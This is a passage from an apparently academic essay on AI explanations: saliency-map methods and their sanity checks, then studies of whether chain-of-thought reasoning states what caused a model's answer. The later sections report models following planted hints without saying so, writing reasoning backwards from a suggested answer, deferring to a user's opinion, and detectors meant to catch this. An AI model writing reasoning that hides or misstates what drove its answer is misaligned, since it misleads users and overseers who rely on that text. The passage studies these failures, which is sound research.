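In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could predict an AI's decisions, which is one of the most common tests. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, with highlights meant to mark the part of the graph it had used. The highlights overlapped with the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each person made 20 predictions without feedback.

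People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish whether small errors are harmless, as Fleisher would expect. More troublingly, some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. And people's ratings of their understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so readers who don't know whether an explanation is correct can't rely on their sense of having understood it.

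A prediction test also can't reveal that someone has mistaken Network 2's algorithm for Network 1's; only questions about changes to the internal units could. Anyone who could answer those questions would know the network's steps. So if a reader wants to know which algorithm ran, a proper test of understanding requires much the same thing as matching the steps.

### Revealing something to someone

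If an explanation has to match a network's steps to reveal its computation, then revealing is a relation between the explanation and the model, and researchers can check whether it holds without knowing who will read the explanation. Walton's similarity condition mentions the mistakes people make, but it concerns people in general and is no easier to meet when a particular reader needs less. For Fleisher and Páez, the relation also includes the reader. The same is true of monitorability, which concerns what a reader of a model's chain of thought can predict or detect.

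The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the wolf classifier. LIME's linear formula matches none of the classifier's steps, but a developer who sees the snow correctly concludes that the classifier relies on it. The accounts also differ on a perfect circuit diagram in a notation that nobody can read, since it matches the steps but gives the reader no understanding. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the practical risk that people end up with either faithful explanations they can't use or friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did.

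The reader does seem to matter, since the unreadable diagram reveals nothing to anyone. But a reader's needs can determine only which question an explanation should answer, and whether the answer is true depends on the model. Fleisher accepts this for loans. If a lender blames an applicant's low income when the network relied on something else, he thinks the lender has failed to give the applicant the explanation they were owed, even if the applicant was satisfied.

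## What saliency maps show of a network's computation

A program calculates the scores in a saliency map from the network, so nobody has to choose words to describe what the network did. This makes the maps a fairly clean test of what an explanation can reveal by depending on a network.

### How programs compute the maps

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score *S* for the class "dog". The simplest map shows the *gradient*, which for each pixel *x*ᵢ is

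∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ.

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. If it is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. A program finds the gradient for every pixel at once by working backwards from the score, layer by layer, and multiplying by the weights on the way. Many image networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. When working backwards, the program ignores any ReLU that was at 0 for this photograph, so the gradient depends on the weights and on which units were active.

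*Guided backpropagation* differs from this calculation only in that each ReLU also discards any negative value that arrives on the way back. The plain gradient usually looks like speckled noise, whereas guided backpropagation produces a crisp drawing of the dog.

The gradient can be 0 for a pixel that matters, because the score may already have levelled off. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by comparing the photograph *x* with a baseline *x*′, often a black image. Pixel *i* gets the score

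(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In effect, the program fades the photograph in from black, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed. The pixels' scores add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′). The scores depend on how the network responds to dimmer versions of the photograph and on the photograph itself. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network relies on its being black.

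*Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network, a common design for images. This layer contains a stack of small grids, each recording where in the photograph some pattern occurs. The program multiplies each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse patch of colour, for example over the dog's head. It depends on the activations in that layer and the network's weights after it. Earlier layers affect it only through those activations.

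### Flipping the inputs of the toy networks

The threshold functions in the toy networks jump from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to an input almost never affects the output, and the gradient is 0 nearly everywhere. Flipping one input at a time gives a more useful map, in which an input matters if flipping it changes the output.

| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Output | Output after flipping *a* | After flipping *b* | After flipping *c* | What matters in Network 1 | What matters in Network 2 |
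|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | *c* | *c* |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing | nothing |

The maps are identical for both networks. This is also true for the other five inputs, because every flip turns one possible input into another, and the networks give the same output on all of them. The maps therefore can't show whether the network computed *h*, or *p* and *q*.

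The last row also looks odd, since the output is on but no input matters. This happens because *c* alone is enough to turn the output on, and so are *a* and *b* together. SHAP's scores are more sensible here. It switches the inputs on one at a time, starting from 0, 0, 0, and credits the input that turns the output on. Averaged over all six possible orders, *c* gets 2/3 of the credit, and *a* and *b* get 1/6 each. But these scores are also the same for both networks.

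Some researchers consider it a virtue for a method to give identical maps for networks that always produce the same outputs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses this requirement, which is called *implementation invariance*. It is reasonable if a map is meant to show how outputs depend on inputs. However, a method that meets it can't show which of two equivalent algorithms ran. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't meet it, so their maps could differ between equivalent networks. Even then, a reader who noticed a brighter patch in one map couldn't work out from it how the algorithms differed.

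### Replacing the weights with random numbers

By 2018, researchers had proposed many kinds of saliency map, often because the results looked convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that doesn't depend on how a map looks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each stage, they recomputed the map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized can't show what the network learned.

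The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

In an integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, changed so much that the signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survived because the method multiplies gradients by the image, which leaves the image recognizable even when the gradients are noise.

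Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector doesn't use a network, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. People expect a network to use the outline of a bird, so they can easily mistake a map that shows the outline for an explanation of what the network did.

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had explained why guided backpropagation behaves this way. Their main proof concerns a small convolutional network with random weights:

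1. The first layer contains many filters, which are small random patterns. The network compares each filter with every patch of the image, and a filter is active on patches that it resembles at least slightly.
2. On the way back, the program adds up the active filters for each patch, weighted by the values that arrive from the layer above.
3. Guided backpropagation has thrown away the negative values, so the active filters can't cancel one another out. They all resemble the patch a little, so their sum resembles it a lot.

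In a random network with enough filters, guided backpropagation produces approximately the input image, whichever class it starts from. The plain gradient, which keeps the negative values, produces only noise in such a network. Nie and colleagues calculated that around a thousand filters should be enough when the patches are small. They saw similar behaviour in a trained network, where guided backpropagation on a picture of a tabby cat produced almost the same map for "tabby" as for other randomly chosen classes.

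A method that fails the randomisation test can still sometimes carry information about a network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered to the trained network and looked different for a random network. The original failures may therefore be partly due to images in which a single object fills most of the picture.

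Passing the test doesn't establish much either, since it can show that a map tracks the network but not that the map is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a checksum of the network's activations would also change whenever anyone randomised the weights, and nobody could learn from it what the network had used.

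### One score for opposite behaviour

A less ambitious reader might not care about the algorithm and might only want to know what would happen if one feature of the input changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can't reliably answer even this. Their theorem covers any method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients:

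- *Completeness*: the features' scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns $40,000 a 60% chance of approval, while the average over the baseline is 50%. By completeness, income must score 0.1, whether the chance of approval rises or falls with income around $40,000, as long as the rest of the curve keeps the average at 50%. The applicant therefore can't infer from the positive score that a raise would improve their chance of approval, and it could reduce it.

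The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions. The feature must vary continuously near the input. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the reader cares about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks generally meet this last condition.

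Suppose a reader uses the score to decide whether approval rises or falls with income. Let *s* be the reader's chance of being right in the worst case where it rises, and *t* the chance in the worst case where it falls. Then

*s* + *t* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already gives ½ + ½ = 1. The proof works because, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

This result does not apply to the plain gradient if the changes are small enough, because the gradient is the slope at the input. For larger changes, the gradient can mislead, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to the curve farther away.

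The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods could work better on trained networks in practice. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was rather harsh because it used individual pixels, which rarely make much difference. The researchers recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model many times, which answers these questions directly without a saliency map.

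*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a computer-checked proof. When two features are correlated, as a borrower's income and rent might be, equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models, and order every pair of features. This matters to someone using a model to learn about borrowers in general. It is hardly a defect for someone investigating one particular network, because the ranking should change if another network relies on different features.

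### What people conclude from the maps

People usually want more from a saliency map than the location of influential pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps for game-playing networks. Forty were attempts to explain the network's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to check them.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap in the wall lets the ball through to the top, where it can destroy many bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the gap, and a popular claim is that the network has learned to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways in an editable version of the game. If the network had learned to recognise gaps, the highlight should have moved with the gap and stayed about equally strong. Instead, it grew stronger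 when they moved the bricks right and weaker when they moved them left. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

In another game, Amidar, the maps often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's figure. When Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score, the network played worse, to a degree that depended on the kind of alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed at most a weak relation between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached.

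The Breakout result counts more against the story about aiming than against the map. The pixels around that gap may really have affected that move because of their position on the screen. The Amidar score is worse for the maps, because the network's behaviour changed in ways they didn't reflect. In both cases, the recommendation to use maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them seems right.

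Another kind of experiment tests whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do, which is roughly the ability Páez asks for. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples along with the network's successes and mistakes, and half also saw saliency maps for the examples. Participants earned a bonus for every correct prediction.

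People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The maps helped people notice particular features the network was sensitive to, but knowing about a feature apparently didn't let them predict whether the network would succeed on a new photograph. Leavitt and Morcos describe an earlier study, on a system that answered questions about pictures, in which maps didn't improve predictions at all.

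In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) point out that even when several kinds of saliency map agree, they could all give the same wrong explanation, and that researchers usually have no known correct explanation to check them against. Several methods that multiply gradients by the input, for instance, could all reproduce the outline of the same bird, and their agreement would then reveal nothing about the network. Schuster and Boge therefore want evidence that each method gives consistent results across related cases before anyone compares the methods.

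### The horse and the copyright tag

Despite these problems, researchers have used maps to find faults that nobody had suspected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems that recognised objects in photographs, a deep network and an older classifier based on statistical summaries called Fisher vectors. Both were good at recognising horses.

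The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the system and divides it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score. The deep network's map highlighted a horse and its rider. The other classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, where many horse pictures carried a copyright watermark. For years, neither the organisers nor the participants of the competition that used the photographs had noticed this.

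Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The older classifier became much less confident that the pictures showed horses, while the deep network's decision hardly changed. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The map showed where the classifier was getting its evidence, but not whether it was responding to the letters or to some texture they created, or how it combined the tag with evidence from the rest of the picture. The map alone also couldn't rule out that the bright corner was an artefact of LRP. For some networks, one version of LRP gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input, which tends to reproduce the image regardless of the weights. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier then labelled a horse, confirmed that the classifier was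 using the tag.

A single map also covers only one photograph. To find out how often the classifier used the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program to group the maps for all the horse pictures, and it found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding scenery; tags on upright pictures; and tags on wide pictures. The program also showed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain padding around the edges of the picture, a fault that people inspecting the maps by eye had missed.

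### Models built to support attribution

The methods so far try to explain networks that nobody trained to be explainable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the opposite approach. Their team, which includes Adebayo, trained a language model called Steerling-8B so that scores for its inputs and internal concepts would meet two conditions:

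- *Agreement*: the scores predict, within a set tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output.
- *Validity*: the intervention puts the model into a kind of state that it encountered in training.

Validity addresses a long-standing problem with baselines. An ordinary language model has never learned to treat a string of zeros as a missing word, so its response to zeros may not mean much. Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden words, so it has a symbol that stands for a hidden word. Madsen and colleagues use this symbol as the baseline for integrated gradients.

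Agreement is a stronger requirement than passing a randomisation test, but it always concerns a particular set of interventions. For the toy networks with the input 111, flipping gives every input a score of 0. Those scores correctly predict the effect of switching off any single input, but not the effect of switching off both *a* and *c*, which turns the output off. Even scores that correctly predicted the effect of every possible change to the inputs would be the same for Network 1 and Network 2.

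Steerling-8B's scores for concepts are more promising in this respect, because they are about something inside the model. Just before the output, the model represents its state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. More than 33,000 of the concepts come from a library that the team built before training, with a label and a description for each. The model also learns concepts of its own, which have no labels. The score of a possible next word *y* is then

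ℓ(*y*) = Σ φ*c*(*y*) + ρ(*y*),

where φ*c*(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c*, and ρ(*y*) is the contribution of the remainder. This equation is exact, so removing a concept at that point changes the word's score by precisely the concept's contribution. Similar scores for *h*, or for *p* and *q*, could distinguish the toy networks, which scores for *a*, *b* and *c* can never do.

These concept scores explain only the last step. They can show that the concept of state elections raised a word's score, but not how the model came to activate that concept. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also point out that a label may be incomplete. If a concept labelled "sports" also carried information about gender, its score would be accurate, but a reader would misunderstand what it measured.

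The loss of ability seems modest. Steerling-8B's average on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explainable AI remains divided because researchers have mostly neglected the causal models that could settle their disputes. An exact causal model of a large network would have billions of parts, so Karimi recommends simplifying it by causal abstraction. A layer of labelled concepts supplies some of the variables for the simplified model, but does not show how the network computes them.

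### How the maps fare on each account

The plain gradient does best under the tracking view. If we read its map only as a claim about how much the score would change if a pixel were brightened slightly, the map is correct by definition, and a different slope would have produced a different map. So the gradient meets Lewis's two conditions for that claim. Guided backpropagation often fails the discrimination condition, since very different networks can give nearly the same map. But even the gradient map describes only how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and meeting Lewis's conditions doesn't make it a description of an algorithm.

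The gradient also passes the test of natural dependence, because a program can compute it, or an LRP map, without representing anything about horses. That is how a map could highlight a tag that nobody had thought to look for. Guided backpropagation is natural enough too, but its map depends mostly on the input, so it shows more about the image than about the network. The claim that the Breakout agent aims at gaps fails the test even if the map passes, because the idea came from people who knew how a good player would behave.

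Whether maps preserve real similarities depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who slightly misjudges the edge of a bright patch will think of a neighbouring patch, which is a harmless mistake about where the evidence was. But mistakes about how the network used the evidence can be much larger. Some maps show the size of each score but not its sign, so a network that treated snow as evidence for a wolf could look the same as one that treated it as evidence against. Readers cannot tell Networks 1 and 2 apart because their maps always look the same.

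A map of the inputs cannot meet the standard of matching steps, because it contains no intermediate variables to compare with *h* or swap between runs. Grad-CAM starts from an internal layer, but it adds the grids together, so the resulting map doesn't show what each pattern contributed. Steerling-8B's concept scores give researchers one real step to check.

If the test is whether a saliency map helps its reader understand the network, the result varies from reader to reader. Fleisher could treat the horse map as a successful idealization, since it left out nearly everything the classifier did but drew attention to a cause that mattered. It gave Lapuschkin and colleagues enough understanding to test whether adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari would make the classifier label it a horse. In the study with cats and horses, however, people who saw maps predicted the network's answers only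 slightly better than people who didn't, so the maps probably gave them little understanding of this kind.

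## Whether written reasoning names what caused the answer

A chain of thought is written in words, so readers don't have to interpret it as they would a bright patch on a heatmap. It often gives reasons for the answer, but these may not be the reasons that produced it, as readers naturally assume. Researchers can test this by adding a reason for a particular answer to the question and checking whether the model mentions it.

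### The hint experiment

The experiment usually has three steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example A.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the chain of thought says that the professor's opinion played a part.

The two prompts differ only in the hint, so a change to C is good evidence that the hint caused it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate at which a model picks the hinted option without any hint. On this measure, all eleven models in the study sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, but some did it about ten times as often as others.

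Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

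In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two newer models that write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that, in the same study, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The kind of hint also matters. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful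 hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a lower figure: by default, 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. This figure isn't comparable with Chen's or Young's because it covers every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that ignored the hint and worked out the right answer could leave the hint out and still explain its answer accurately.

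When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That conclusion seems hasty, because a model can find the hint by rereading the question when asked.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference to how often they reported hints. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but it also lowered their accuracy and made them follow the hints more often. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. But Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" could have counted as a report, and both percentages may be too high.

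### The case against chains of thought as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can't explain a model's answer unless someone checks it by other means. For them, a faithful text describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. They set four requirements:

- *Causal relevance*: changing a step, for example by negating it, would affect the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other cause.
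- *Completeness*: the text includes all the critical causes.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

Barez and colleagues write at one point that soundness isn't strictly required, since models can reason badly, and at another that all four of their requirements are necessary. The first claim seems right, because an accurate record of a bad argument is still accurate. For completeness, they expect a text to describe only the causes that matter, not every internal step, and they cite Fleisher's work on idealization.

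Their evidence includes the hint experiments and two other kinds of failure. In one, a model corrects a mistake without saying so. It might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later, so something other than the written steps must have supplied the 13. In the other, a model takes a shortcut that it doesn't mention. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers add up to, but described the school method of carrying the 1. Haiku gave that description when asked how it had found the answer, though, so it is weaker evidence about chains of thought.

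Barez and colleagues doubt that larger models or better training will solve the problem, because a language model does many things at once, while text presents one step after another. A model might find the square root of 144 both by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 and by calculating it, then write down only one of these methods. This is a good reason to expect chains of thought to be incomplete, but a weaker reason to expect them to be false, since the model may have actually used the method it wrote down.

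They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text shows how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

They propose that researchers should not treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation, but test its faithfulness with rigorous methods and report the results alongside any claim that relies on it. The strictest test they suggest is to find the activations that correspond to each written step and disable them to see whether the answer changes. They still think people should read chains of thought, which they consider useful for communication and monitoring.

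### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

Written reasoning can be accurate even if it omits some influences on the answer. A doctor can accurately explain a diagnosis by pointing to a patient's rash, without mentioning every similar past patient who influenced her judgement. Researchers accept omissions in other explanations of networks, such as attribution graphs that leave part of a computation in error terms.

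Written reasoning can also be true even if the answer doesn't depend on it, so an influence that bypasses the reasoning doesn't necessarily make it false. For example, a model might settle an easy question at once, write an accurate account of how it did so, and then give the answer it already had.

Some chains of thought are false, however. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude presented 0.8 as the calculated value of a cosine and derived 4 from it. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards, picking 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

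Most hint experiments can't distinguish such cases from mere omissions, because they only check whether the model mentions the hint. But a hint that changes an answer is a bigger influence than the doctor's earlier patients. It explains why the model chose C and not A, because the experimenter changed nothing else. Leaving the hint out can mislead a reader even if every sentence is true, as when the lender didn't tell the applicant that it would have approved a man.

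Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a faithful explanation must also be complete. Barez and colleagues say it must. If faithfulness requires only that the text's claims about the causes be true, a model can meet that standard by saying little. On either definition, if the text omits a decisive hint, the reader doesn't learn why the model gave that answer.

Barez and colleagues also consider the objection that people rationalize too, so we would be holding models to a higher standard than ourselves. They think a higher standard is fair. People in important jobs face cross-examination with documents and other evidence, and training can teach a model to conceal its objectives in a way people don't normally learn. We may also inspect a model's activations at will, which we have no right to do with people's thoughts.

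### Measuring what omission hides

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, responded to an earlier version of Barez's paper. They ran the hint experiment on three small language models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They argue that many of these chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model has to compress a complicated process into a few sentences.

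If that were so, a model that wrote several chains of thought for the same question might mention the hint in one of them. Suppose a model writes *n* texts that end in the hinted answer, and *c* of them mention the hint. If we pick *k* of the texts at random, the chance that at least one mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 4 mentions in 16 texts, the chance is 25% for one text and about 73% for four.

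When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 texts from Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose when the hint was in the formatting, such as black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of compression. They argue that if models were only occasionally faithful by luck, the chance should have risen for all kinds of hint.

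This isn't very convincing. The formula's result rises with the number of texts whenever a model occasionally mentions a hint, and stays nearly flat when it almost never does. Readers also normally get one text, not 16. Chen found that the texts that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer, which suggests that models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

The 90% figure also relies on another language model's decisions about which texts mentioned the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava checked those decisions by hand, only 36% of the mentions the model had found were real. They repeated some of their other tests using only texts that contained no words from the hint and got the same results, but those tests don't correct the 90% figure.

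In those other tests, researchers replaced the text with dots or made the model forget individual steps, and many texts that had failed the hint test passed. But passing shows only that the model uses its chain of thought or relies on what a step contains. A model can use a text that is false about where the answer came from, as with the pasted claim about the town's records.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and let *t* and *t*ₕ be the chains of thought the model writes for each. If *p*(*x*, *t*) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question *x* and text *t*, then, averaged over many questions,

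direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *t*) − *p*(*x*, *t*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *t*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *t*).

To find the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. For example, if the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original reasoning and 35% with the reasoning written with the hint, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

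So the hint affected the answer partly by changing what the model wrote. This doesn't rule out rationalization. If the model favoured C because of the professor and then wrote the best case it could for C, the written case could still influence its answer and produce an indirect effect. Barez and colleagues now concede that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

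### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

One could train models to leave fewer influences out of their written reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning lets a second language model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer an altered question. The simulator sees a question with a hint, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

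The model gets no reward for ignoring hints, so it can keep deferring to professors as long as its written reasoning states this. It also loses reward if it attributes its answer to a hint that had no effect.

In one example, someone asked whether it was wrong to have eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving. The prompt added that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote that taking the donut was minor and answered "no". After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and it again answered "no". Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the model answered "yes", so the new text was correct that the user's view had changed the answer.

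On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, before training the simulator caught 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Simulators that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the written reasoning.

The method did much less for ordinary variations on a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The simulator's accuracy on these rose by about 2 percentage points, and on some datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than from the reasoning. The method also helped less with hints against an option than with hints in favour of one. In one large model, a score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for hints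 against. This suggests that models learned to report one kind of influence but did not become much better at reporting causes in general.

The reward also depends only on inputs and outputs, so a model could learn to report accurately which parts of a question mattered without reporting what it did with them. Saliency maps of the inputs have the same limitation.

### Comparing the text with the activations

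Researchers have also begun to look for unmentioned causes inside models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained a simple classifier on activations from the end of the chain of thought. The classifier could identify which option the hint favoured even when the model had not mentioned the hint, but it could also do so when the model had not followed the hint. Finding this information in the activations therefore doesn't show that the text left out a cause, because the information is there whether or not the hint caused the answer.

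In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to compare a model's written reasoning with its computation. For each sentence of the reasoning, they picked out a few informative words and traced which internal features had contributed to them. They combined these results into a diagram of how the steps depended on one another, then made a second diagram of the displayed reasoning. They measured the mismatch between the two and treated a large one as a sign of unfaithfulness.

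Shen and colleagues' detector agreed with human labels for 69% to 78% of texts, depending on the subject. In the full collection of labelled texts, 68% of those on logic and 77% of those on algebra count as faithful, so a detector that called everything faithful would do nearly as well on those subjects if the texts they used had a similar balance. Performance usually fell by more than half when they trained the detector on algebra and tested it on another subject, or the reverse. The second diagram came from the model's activations while it processed the sentences, so the method compares two kinds of internal evidence with each other but compares neither with what a reader would take the words to mean.

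In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which words a model's internal state at each layer makes it more likely to produce later. They looked for words that distinguished faithful from unfaithful texts, then checked at which layers and how far into the reasoning those words appeared. Their detector averaged about 74% to 75% on a measure that gives 50% for calling every text faithful.

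However, the activations came from two small models that reread the texts, most of which other models had written. The rereading models had access only to the question and the text, so a sufficiently careful reader could have found whatever the detector picked up. The result may be useful for spotting suspicious reasoning, but it provides little evidence about what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

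The labels used to test both detectors also have a problem. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined the benchmark that Shen and colleagues used, which also supplied most of Wang's datasets. They found that 69% of the texts people had labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Given a random pair of one faithful and one unfaithful text, guessing that the one with the wrong answer is unfaithful, and tossing a coin when both are right or both are wrong, would be correct about 70% of the time. A detector could therefore score well partly by noticing mistakes.

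When Angdembay and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, none of the automatic measures they tried did detectably better than chance, although a language model that judged the texts still did. Classifiers trained on activations worked for wrong answers in one model and for correct answers in another. The labels themselves may be wrong, because the annotators read the texts and had no access to the computation. The trigonometry case is more convincing than any of these scores, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model that wrote the text had reached its answer. So far, such tracing takes too much work to use on every text.

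### Photograph, painting or statement

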